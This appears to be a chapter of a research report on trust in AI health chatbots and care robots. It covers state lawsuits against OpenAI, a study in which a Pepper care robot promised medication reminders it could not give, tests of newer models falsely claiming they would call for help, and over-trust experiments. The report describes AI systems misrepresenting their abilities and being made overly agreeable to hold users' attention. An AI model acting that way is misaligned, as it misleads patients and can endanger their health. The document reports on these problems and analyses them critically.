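On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and the harms they list include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions and assisting suicide. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits also dispute the company's claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and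 reliable. The states share the same lawyers, and their complaints share large passages of text, so the suits are not eight independent findings.

*8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suits also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

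Florida had brought a similar suit in June, with more detail on medicine. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT to manage their health care, without mentioning that it can be wrong. It also cites the case of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT had told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

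The states have to show that OpenAI's marketing misled people, but not that ChatGPT claimed a licence. The Consumer Federation of America found that ChatGPT made no such claims when tested in 2025. Misleading marketing may be harder to prove than a fake licence number, because a court must decide what an ordinary person would take words like "safe" and "reliable" to promise about medical answers.

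OpenAI's published response mostly concerned teenagers. Its spokesperson pointed to protections for younger users and offered to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Some private plaintiffs argue that a chatbot's medical advice can amount to unlicensed practice even if the chatbot claims no credentials. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes another. This theory, if courts accept it, would reach much further than AB 489, because a general chatbot could break the law by giving advice specific enough to resemble a doctor's.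 These are allegations from cases that went badly enough for someone to sue, so they can't show how often ChatGPT's medical advice is dangerous.

### Whether disclosure helps people who already know

SB 243 and Utah's law both rely partly on telling users that a chatbot is not human. Michal Luria's objection to similar state bills, that nearly all users already know this, applies here too. Someone who picks "Therapist" from a list that also includes fictional characters and film stars, and gets an answer within a second, is unlikely to think a psychologist is typing. On this view, the reminders annoy users and let companies look responsible.

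The objection is largely right about reminders, but users who know they are talking to an AI may still be at risk. In the study of dark patterns described earlier, Joshi and colleagues argue that such designs exploit habits, like returning a favour or responding to warmth, that persist even in people who are fully aware that they are talking to an AI. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports that Meta's therapist bots used many of the study's patterns. If awareness gives so little protection, lawmakers have more reason to restrict the conduct itself, as Utah does with targeted advertising and AB 489 does with titles.

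Users can know that a chatbot is a machine and still be wrong about more important things. They may reasonably assume that a regulator has approved it, that a clinician reviews the chats, or that privacy law protects them. The notice "I am an AI" doesn't correct these assumptions, because software can have all of these safeguards. A more useful notice would tell users that no licensed professional is involved and that the company can use what they write, and it would stay on screen after the first few messages.

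## A care robot that promised medication reminders it could not give

The therapist chatbots misled people about their qualifications, and a care robot can also mislead people about its abilities. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested a robot that agreed to remind people to take their medicines, although its software had no reminder function. Someone who relies on such a promise may miss a dose without noticing.

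### What the robot promised

Medical ethics researchers at the University of Potsdam ran a commercial elderly-care app on Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. The app offered fitness exercises, games and a conversation mode, which sent the user's words to OpenAI's ChatGPT and had Pepper speak the reply. The developer advertised that the robots would "relieve nursing staff in their everyday work". The app usually refused to answer medical questions, so the researchers expected it to refuse requests for medication reminders too.

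Four testers spoke to the robot in German, in three kinds of conversation:

- **Direct requests.** They asked, in one of five wordings, whether it could remind them to take their medication. If it agreed, they asked for a reminder in two hours.
- **Guided dialogues.** They followed a flow chart that began with a simple question, such as "Who are you?", and then asked about any relevant function the robot mentioned.
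- **Free conversations.** They played a care-home resident who wanted to find out whether the robot could set a medication reminder. They also asked for reminders to take ibuprofen, a painkiller, together with torasemide, a drug that makes the body pass more water. The two drugs can interact dangerously.

| | Direct requests | Guided dialogues | Free conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 170 | 30 | 40 |
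| Completed | 154 | 28 | 36 |
| Robot said it could set reminders | 154 | 28 | 31 |
| Robot confirmed a medication reminder | 154 | 28 | 28 |
| Robot raised medication reminders unprompted | not tested | 26 | 3 |
| Robot presented itself as caring and supportive | not tested | 28 | 7 |

Crashes and speech-recognition problems ended the other attempts. The paper reports unprompted offers in "26 out of 30" guided dialogues in its text, but in 92.7% of them in a table. Since 26 of 30 is 86.7% and 26 of 28 is 92.9%, the researchers probably meant 26 of the 28 completed dialogues.

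The robot confirmed every direct request, but this is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers reset the app after each wording rather than after each attempt, so an earlier "yes" may have stayed in the conversation and made the next one more likely. They did reset it after every free conversation, and the robot still confirmed a reminder in 78% of those.

In all 28 of these free conversations, the robot also agreed to remind the user to take the two interacting drugs and gave no warning. No reminder would have come, but a resident could easily have understood the agreement as approval of the combination.

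No residents took part, so the study cannot show how many would have relied on the robot or missed a dose.

### Refusal in English, agreement in German

Before turning to Pepper, the researchers asked several versions of ChatGPT for medication reminders in August 2024. Every version declined in English, but in German they agreed and asked what time the user needed to take the medicine. Occasional tests in French, Spanish and Mandarin produced similar promises. The cause is unknown, but *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of LLMs in health communication, notes that developers build these models mostly on English-language data. OpenAI may have found and fixed the problem in English first.

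A safety test in English would therefore have passed a model that made false promises in the language the residents speak. The results also changed over time. A few days later, the researchers could no longer get the paid version to make the false promise in German. They suspect their repeated testing influenced the model, though an unannounced update could also explain the change. After OpenAI introduced a memory function, the false promise came back in some of their accounts, again only in languages other than English.

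So a developer needs to test the finished product in every language it is sold in, and repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes. The robot's developer could also have solved the reminder problem more simply by connecting the conversation mode to a real alarm. As Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out, conventional software with fixed rules could easily handle reminders.

### Whether newer models still do it

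The models in the Pepper study are now old. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for a similar fault. Each model received a role, such as assistant in a bar or at a water park, but no information about what it could do. It then received a description of an injury or a dispute. None had tools, so a reply such as "I'll call the police" was false.

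The rate of false claims depended heavily on how many people were speaking. In a bar scene with several speakers, GPT-5.6 claimed an action it could not take in 61% of sessions, and each of the other seven models did so in at least 98%. When one person described the same kind of incident alone, five of the eight models did so in 1% of sessions or fewer. This is a concern for care homes, where a resident, a relative and a nurse may all talk to the robot at once. But GPT-5.6 made false claims in 95% of sessions even with a single speaker, when that person reported a fight over a poolside spot.

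Lee's scoring was strict, counting even "do you want me to call the staff?" as a false claim because the model had no way to call anyone. Each scene had only one wording, and none involved robots or medicines. The study is good evidence that current models still claim abilities they lack, but it does not show how often a current care robot would promise a reminder.

The models rarely made such claims in scenes of partner violence. Lee suggests that training has taught them to refer people to real help in those situations. Lee recommends that developers state a system's limits explicitly. This seems sensible, but the study did not test it, because none of the scenes included such a statement.

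Robot researchers don't seem to do this routinely. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) reviewed the instructions given to LLM-driven robots in ten studies. Nine defined the robot's identity and six defined its task. None stated what the robot could sense, remember or do, and none had it disclose that it ran on an LLM. The sample was small and hand-picked. It covered research projects, so commercial developers may be more careful. Ashok and colleagues propose a template that includes the robot's limits and what it should do when it is unsure. For Pepper, an obvious first attempt would be an instruction that it cannot set reminders and should send the person to a nurse.

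Asking users whether they like a robot is unlikely to reveal the fault. *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* reports a pilot in a clinical setting where patients gave the robot an average of 2.13 on a user-experience scale from −3 to 3. A resident who has just heard that a reminder is set also has good reason to rate the robot highly.

### Whether it is deception if nobody intended it

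The philosopher Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robot deception:

- **External state deception** is about the outside world. A robot might tell a resident that two drugs are safe together when they are not.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, such as a reminder function or affection.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability that the robot has. For example, it might turn its eyes away while filming with another camera.

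Danaher worries most about hidden state deception. He argues that people can expect loyalty from a robot that acts as a friend or carer, so it is a kind of betrayal for the robot to conceal what it does against their interests. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide also call the false reminder a betrayal, but this stretches Danaher's account, because he thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He argues that we judge other people's feelings and abilities by how they behave, since we cannot look inside them, so we are entitled to treat a robot's care as genuine if it consistently behaves as if it cares.

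That argument is much more convincing for affection than for reminders, because a reminder either comes at three o'clock or does not. Danaher accepts that a signal is deceptive if the robot's other behaviour contradicts it, and a robot that stays silent contradicts its promise to give a reminder. But the resident gets this evidence only when the dose is already due, and a person who needs reminders may not notice that one is missing.

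Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, object that Danaher underestimates the harm of exaggerating a robot's abilities. Believing that a robot's painted eyes can see may make a person more cautious than necessary, but over-trusting it to give medication reminders it cannot give will make them less careful.

Danaher's definition of robot deception also requires that the false signal serve an ulterior purpose, whether the robot's or someone else's. There is no evidence that anyone wanted this promise. A developer might benefit if its robot seems more capable, but customers would probably be angry when the reminders did not come. Under this definition, the promise was most likely an error.

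Pepper's promise was probably not manipulation either, at least at first. Alberts and colleagues reserve the term "social dark pattern" for designs that use social cues to manipulate people, including by giving them false ideas of what a system can do. They call a social design that harms the user's experience because someone applied it badly an "anti-pattern", which fits Pepper's promise better. But Ranisch and Haltaufderheide told the developer about their results, and a company that knows of such a fault and leaves it in place can no longer call it an accident. One proposal defines manipulation as influencing people without caring how the influence works. By that definition, selling a care robot without checking what it promises already comes close to manipulation.

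*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* argues that well-meant deception in care can be ethical if it leads to better outcomes and does not breach trust. This standard might excuse a robot that feigns affection to comfort a lonely resident, but not one that promises medication reminders it cannot give, because that promise breaches trust and does not improve outcomes.

### Claims on the box and claims in conversation

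Advertising can also mislead buyers about what a robot does. In *Promises, Promises*, Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) collected 174 claims from the packaging, manuals and web pages of four consumer robots costing $139 to $800. Two of the robots were for children and none was for elderly care. One robot, Vector, did not work at all. The researchers tested 64 claims about the other three and confirmed 63.

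This is better than one might expect, but the tests were deliberately lenient, and the researchers spent at most a few minutes on each claim. They could not test broad promises, such as better social skills for children. Customers were less satisfied. In 44 of 168 reviews, they complained of problems such as robots that would not start, update or connect to Wi-Fi.

The one claim they could not confirm was a "secret adventure" on Miko, a children's robot. When they gave the secret command, Miko replied that they had already completed the adventure. This is harmless in a toy, but it resembles what happened with Pepper. A robot can make false claims in conversation even when all its printed claims are true, so checking the packaging and manual is not enough.

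Older people and carers may not be looking for this problem. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland in 2021 and 2022, and showed them a video of Pepper. When participants discussed deception, they mainly talked about the robot imitating a relative's voice. "If it's the son, then it's the son," one older person said. Wangmo and colleagues think the more immediate danger is that people will overestimate what a robot can do, because they can see that Pepper is not human but can't see which functions it has. One carer pointed out that some patients need a person beside them until they have taken the pill, so even a working reminder would not be enough for everyone.

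### Dark patterns with a body, and the limits of consent

Because robots have bodies, they can use some dark patterns that chatbots cannot. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a robot that can hand someone an object but cannot take it back, so the person has to keep it. A robot could also close its eyes and keep recording through cameras elsewhere on its body. *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* (Dula, Rosero and Phillips, 2023) warns that robots in elderly care and children's education could exploit the emotional bonds people form with them.

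These are mostly descriptions of what could happen, and there is little evidence yet on the people most at risk. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found too little evidence to determine which design features deceive people with dementia.

Berzuk and colleagues argue that informed consent is not enough to solve the problem, even if residents and their families know what a robot is and does before deciding whether to use it. They reason that people who know they are talking to a chatbot still respond to it socially, and that these responses tend to be stronger with a physical robot. They cite an experiment in which almost half the participants carried on with a dull task when a robot urged them to, although they knew they could quit at any time. Some said they obeyed because they thought a robot could not respond to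 anything unexpected, so knowing that it was a machine had made them easier to pressure.

The argument is stronger for emotional influence than for false reminders. Most people can understand and act on a notice that the robot cannot remind them to take their medicine, so displaying one on Pepper's tablet would probably help many residents. But a resident with memory problems may forget the notice, especially if the robot then contradicts it, and developers can only warn about faults they have found.

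Berzuk and colleagues therefore look to negligence law, mainly from a Canadian perspective. Bars have a duty to protect customers because they profit from selling alcohol, which weakens customers' judgment. By analogy, a company that uses a friendly face and voice to win a resident's trust would have to make sure the robot can do what it promises, rather than leave the resident to find out.

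## A home health robot that contradicts a person's memory

Pepper promised medication reminders that never came. A robot whose reminders do work can still give them at the wrong time, leaving the user to decide whether to believe the robot or their own memory. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues put people in that position in *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), and about two thirds sided with the robot. The researchers see this as a tendency toward over-trust, but that is hard to establish because the study doesn't determine whether the robot or the person's memory was right.

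### The scenario and the choices

The participants watched a video of a robot rather than meeting one. The video, filmed from the user's point of view, showed a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, acting as a health assistant for a whole family. In it, a fictional user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to add the class to their training record. The robot does so, then says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the time as 5 p.m.

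The researchers made four versions of the video, varying how much the robot explained and how sociable it was. When the user questioned the time, the less transparent robot only stated its information. The more transparent one gave details from its records, mentioning an iPad and the family sharing account, and said the latest schedule put the afternoon medication at 4 p.m. The sociable robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured. The reserved one gave only the necessary health information.

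The researchers recruited 187 people through Prolific, an online platform for study volunteers, and analysed the answers of 176, whose average age was 41. Each participant saw one version and answered as if they were the user. They chose when to take the medicine, listed possible reasons for the mismatch, picked the most likely one and rated their trust in the robot.

| Version of the robot | Robot's time (4 p.m.) | Remembered time (5 p.m.) | Neither |
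|---|---|---|---|
| Little explanation, reserved | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| Little explanation, sociable | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| Detailed explanation, reserved | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| Detailed explanation, sociable | 28 | 13 | 2 |
| All versions | 113 | 53 | 10 |

Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68.1% chose the robot's, significantly more than half. Neither transparency nor sociability made a significant difference, although expressive robots were more persuasive in the experiments described earlier.

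The study does not rule out an effect of transparency. The share of people who followed the robot was 73.5% when it explained little and 62.7% when it explained more. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about three. A detailed explanation may therefore have made people noticeably more sceptical, even though the study did not detect an effect.

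Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions either. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who followed the robot rated its reliability and competence 4.7 on average, and those who followed the memory rated them 4.3, a difference that was not significant. So a person's trust rating did little to predict which time they would choose.

### What the robot's explanation changed

Transparency did change whom people blamed. When the robot explained little, half the participants thought the most likely reason for the mismatch was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering the time. When it gave details, 21.6% thought so, and the share who suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information rose from 4.5% to 35.2%. The detailed explanation had just mentioned a shared family account, so the result shows that people listened to the explanation, but not that transparency in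 general helps them find the source of an error.

The choice of time went along with the suspected cause:

| Likeliest reason given | People | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| User's mistake | 63 | 87.3% |
| Clock change | 16 | 62.5% |
| Fault in the robot or its settings | 35 | 45.7% |
| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 34.3% |

Wang and colleagues stress that many people followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. Of the 70 people who suspected a problem, 28 followed the robot, so most did not. If each explanation led to the same choices whichever robot people saw, the shift in explanations alone would have lowered the share following the transparent robot by about 15 points, compared with an actual fall of about 10 among all 176 participants. This is another reason not to conclude that transparency has no effect on what people do. But participants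 chose a time before they gave their reasons, so some may have blamed the user's memory to justify a choice they had already made.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on what it contains. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot in a simulated emergency when its directions differed from the way the crowd was moving. Explaining why to go left will persuade some people to go left, but an explanation that reveals a shared account gives people a reason to doubt the schedule.

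A robot can also show how sure it is. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students discussed electric circuits with a physically present Furhat robot. They went along with its answer in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. The researchers varied its certainty only on questions where its answer was right, so the robot's hesitation made students reject correct answers more often. The experiment can't show whether hesitation would have protected them from wrong ones. On the two questions where the robot argued for a wrong answer, students with more experience of LLMs were especially likely to be swayed.

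### Accepting is easier, or the record is better

Wang and colleagues suggest "cognitive laziness", another name for automation bias, as one possible reason people followed the robot. They think it may be stronger when the machine looks advanced. This explanation is plausible for someone who hears the same voice every afternoon.

The experiment was not a good test of laziness. Choosing 5 p.m. took exactly as much effort as choosing 4 p.m., and the form did not offer the option of checking the prescription or ringing the pharmacy. Nine people picked "other", and some may have wanted to do that. People could still have been lazy about thinking the problem through, but the study did not measure how hard they thought.

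The alternative explanation is that people chose sensibly. People write schedules down because they forget times, so trusting a calendar over one's own memory of a dentist's appointment is not usually over-trust. The participants also had no memory of their own to rely on. They knew only that a stranger in a video remembered 5 p.m., so they lacked the feeling of certainty that can come with a real memory.

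Whether the bet is sensible depends on two error rates. Let *r* be the chance that the robot's time is wrong and *m* the chance that the person's memory is wrong. Suppose that the two kinds of error are independent, and that one of the two times is right. When they conflict, the probability that the robot is right is

(1 − *r*) × *m* ÷ [(1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × (1 − *m*)].

If a person's memory is wrong 10% of the time and the robot is wrong 2% of the time, the robot is right in about 84% of conflicts. If relatives' accidental edits to the schedule raise the robot's error rate to 20%, it is right in only about 31%. When the two error rates are equal, each is equally likely to be right. A robot that is right on most days can therefore still be less reliable than its user's memory when the two disagree.

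The study did not tell participants how often the robot or their own memory was wrong. A better test would give them both error rates, or let them learn both from experience, and then raise the robot's error rate from below that of memory to above it. People who trust the record for good reasons should switch to the remembered time once the robot becomes less reliable than memory, while people who accept the robot's word because that is easier would mostly keep following it. It would also help to add a way to check the time that took a minute or two. If people were deferring to the robot out of laziness, few would use the check even when the robot was wrong about as often as they were.

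Even then, the likelier time is not always the one to choose, because taking a particular drug an hour early might be harmless and an hour late risky, or the reverse. Unless the researchers also decide which time was correct, the study cannot yield an over-reliance rate *o* or an acceptance rate for right answers *a*, and 68.1% is only an overall acceptance rate for a single piece of advice.

The argument for trusting records is weaker if people read them as stronger evidence than they are. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) warns that this may happen. For example, a dispenser may record that someone took a pill out, and a carer may conclude that the person swallowed it. In the study, 53 people tried three versions of a medication system. One asked for confirmation before logging a dose, one logged it automatically but offered an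 undo button, and one was fully automatic. Participants rated the fully automatic version lower on trust, transparency and autonomy, although it interrupted them least. They apparently cared about more than saving effort, but they were rating a prototype, and their ratings do not show who would have caught a wrong entry.

### Robots that people had just seen fail

Two older experiments come closer to the missing test, because they let some participants see that the robot was unreliable. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead people one at a time to a meeting room. With some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. While each participant sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Outside the room, the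 robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway participants had entered through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The team then tested other failures on smaller groups. In some trials the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, and in others it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all the volunteers followed the robot regardless of its earlier performance, but this is true only of the main experiment. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants across all the experiments followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

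Most participants were college students, and the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. A student might reasonably have assumed that whoever put the robot there knew about an exit that visitors did not. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. That explanation fits the main experiment fairly well, but it does not justify following the robot toward a blocked, dark room.

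In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied trust in a robot without an emergency or time pressure. Forty people aged 19 to 60 each came alone to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so a household robot received them. For some it worked properly, and for others it misread their instructions and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and to log in with a password it supplied.

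People who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but their compliance did not differ from that of other participants. Compliance did depend on whether an action could be undone, so participants were still giving some thought to consequences.

The participants' reasons offer some support for both explanations. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) sorted their comments into overlapping categories. Twenty-six of the 40 described just following instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode" and which resembles cognitive laziness. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Those people may have reasonably trusted the university not to let them ruin a stranger's post.

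These experiments are stronger evidence of over-trust than the memory study, because participants had seen the robot fail and still did as it asked. But neither involved patients or medicines. Participants also faced a real robot, unlike those in the memory study, and this seems to matter. In earlier virtual versions of the evacuation, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase reliance, perhaps because people hand over responsibility when the stakes are high. If so, a video about pills could understate how many people would obey a robot at home. It could also overstate the number, because people at home would have a real memory and a labelled box to check the robot's claim against.

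*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This shows high reliance, but not necessarily over-reliance, because the robot was leading them to a way out.

### Parents and robotic exoskeletons

When a child uses a health robot, the parent may be the one who trusts it and the child the one who gets hurt. *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, 2018) surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that a child wears to help with walking. It asked how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing one. Fifty-three percent would typically trust the child, and another 9% would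 trust the child completely. Only 16% were somewhat or very concerned.

At the time, such devices gave limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions, and one manufacturer warned against using its exoskeleton on stairs, so the parents' confidence looks misplaced. But as Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge, the question asked about trust in the child. A father who knows his daughter is careful might answer "typically trust" because he expects her to stay off the stairs. The survey also had no matching question about the same child without the exoskeleton, so it can't show that the device made parents accept more risk.

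The sample was unusual too. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups over two days. About two thirds of the parents had a master's or other advanced degree, and three quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high share for such expensive equipment. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not rule out repeat responses. The result is a reason to train families before they take such a device home, but it is weak evidence of how common over-trust is.

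### What a study in patients' homes would have to record

None of these studies followed patients who lived with a health robot and relied on it for their own treatment. Over months, a patient's trust could grow or weaken. A patient who sees the schedule go wrong twice may start checking it, while one who has had a year of correct reminders may stop reading the label. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked properly for two years and then made one serious mistake. They also describe a person with dementia who takes an overdose because a faulty robot repeats the same reminder. A record of whether they had already taken the dose would be useful to such a person, but a video study with healthy volunteers provides very little evidence of how they would use it.

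A home study would need an up-to-date copy of each prescription that the robot could not alter, a log of every reminder, and some way of knowing what the patient took and whether they checked first. It would also have to record who edited the schedule. Wang and colleagues point out that relatives may change a shared robot's settings by accident, and that an abusive partner could do so deliberately.

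Researchers could plant harmless errors, such as a wrong time for a stretching exercise, but could not ethically plant dangerous ones in a patient's medication schedule. They could instead count real medication errors as they occurred, with a pharmacist ready to step in. Real errors might be rare, so the study would have to run for a long time or include many homes. But it would measure the robot's actual error rate and how often patients noticed its mistakes.

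## Wrong medical answers that lay people trusted, and what people do with advice

Researchers can safely study misplaced trust by showing volunteers written medical answers that physicians have already graded. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with 300 people. Participants rated weak AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In a larger trial at the University of Oxford, people could question a chatbot themselves. Most still chose the wrong level of care, partly because they left out symptoms or passed over the chatbot's correct suggestion.

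### Weak answers that read well

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe", and as low accuracy if most judgments were "maybe" or "no". 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy. The experiments used 30 of each, along with 30 of the doctors' replies.

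About 100 people took part in each experiment, and each read ten randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written the answers. They imagined they were the patient, said whether each answer was valid, and rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

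| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

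Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness. They rated the low-accuracy ones slightly higher on average, but those differences were not significant, so the evidence supports equal trust rather than greater trust. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, participants accepted 95% of the better AI answers (*a*) and 87% of the weaker ones (*o*), so their calibrated trust (*a* − *o*) was only 0.08.

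In one published example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A doctor said no, and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that lets the air out. GPT-3's reply sounds careful, and a reader without medical training would find nothing suspicious in it.

The doctors' replies set a low standard for comparison. HealthTap physicians write short, sometimes hurried answers, and one published example about taping an athlete's fingers is full of typing errors. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer, so some of the AI's advantage probably came from clearer writing.

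### How bad the "low accuracy" answers were

The study's title says that people over-trust AI, which is true only if the low-accuracy answers were bad. Some may not have been, because three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group. The physicians graded accuracy, completeness and strength but not harm, although the abstract calls the advice "potentially harmful".

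The four physicians also knew that they were grading an AI. In another test, six other physicians graded a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and their accuracy grades for the two did not differ significantly. Three of the original four gave the AI significantly lower grades. Some of the gap between expert and lay opinion may therefore reflect the experts' distrust of AI. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge this bias but do not account for it in their main conclusion.

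The experiments tested readers, not how often today's models are wrong. Shekar and colleagues expect the result to hold for newer models because these can still make things up. This is plausible as a claim about readers, since a mistake should be at least as hard to notice in a better-written answer, but the 44% figure applies only to GPT-3.

### Ten medical scenarios in the Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole exchange between person and chatbot, rather than reactions to a finished answer, with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant worked through up to two of ten doctor-written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

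Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group in the autumn of 2024.

They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant asked the questions.

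| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Random guessing would have got the level of care right 20% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the cause is a bleed around the brain.

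One result does look like over-trust. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes, even though they had done no better.

### Where the exchange broke down

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario and in about 69% when a participant described it. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer in at most about a third of cases. Information went missing both when participants described the scenario to the chatbot and when they used its replies to write their answers.

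Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario, for example, never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small omissions could change the advice. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked when the headache started, so the chatbot, which didn't ask, is at least as much at fault as the user, who didn't know that the timing mattered.

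The models made mistakes too. One focused its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended that a user who was supposed to be in Britain call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Participants had trouble telling the chatbots' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct. If all the listed conditions came from the chatbots, participants were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct suggestion as a wrong one.

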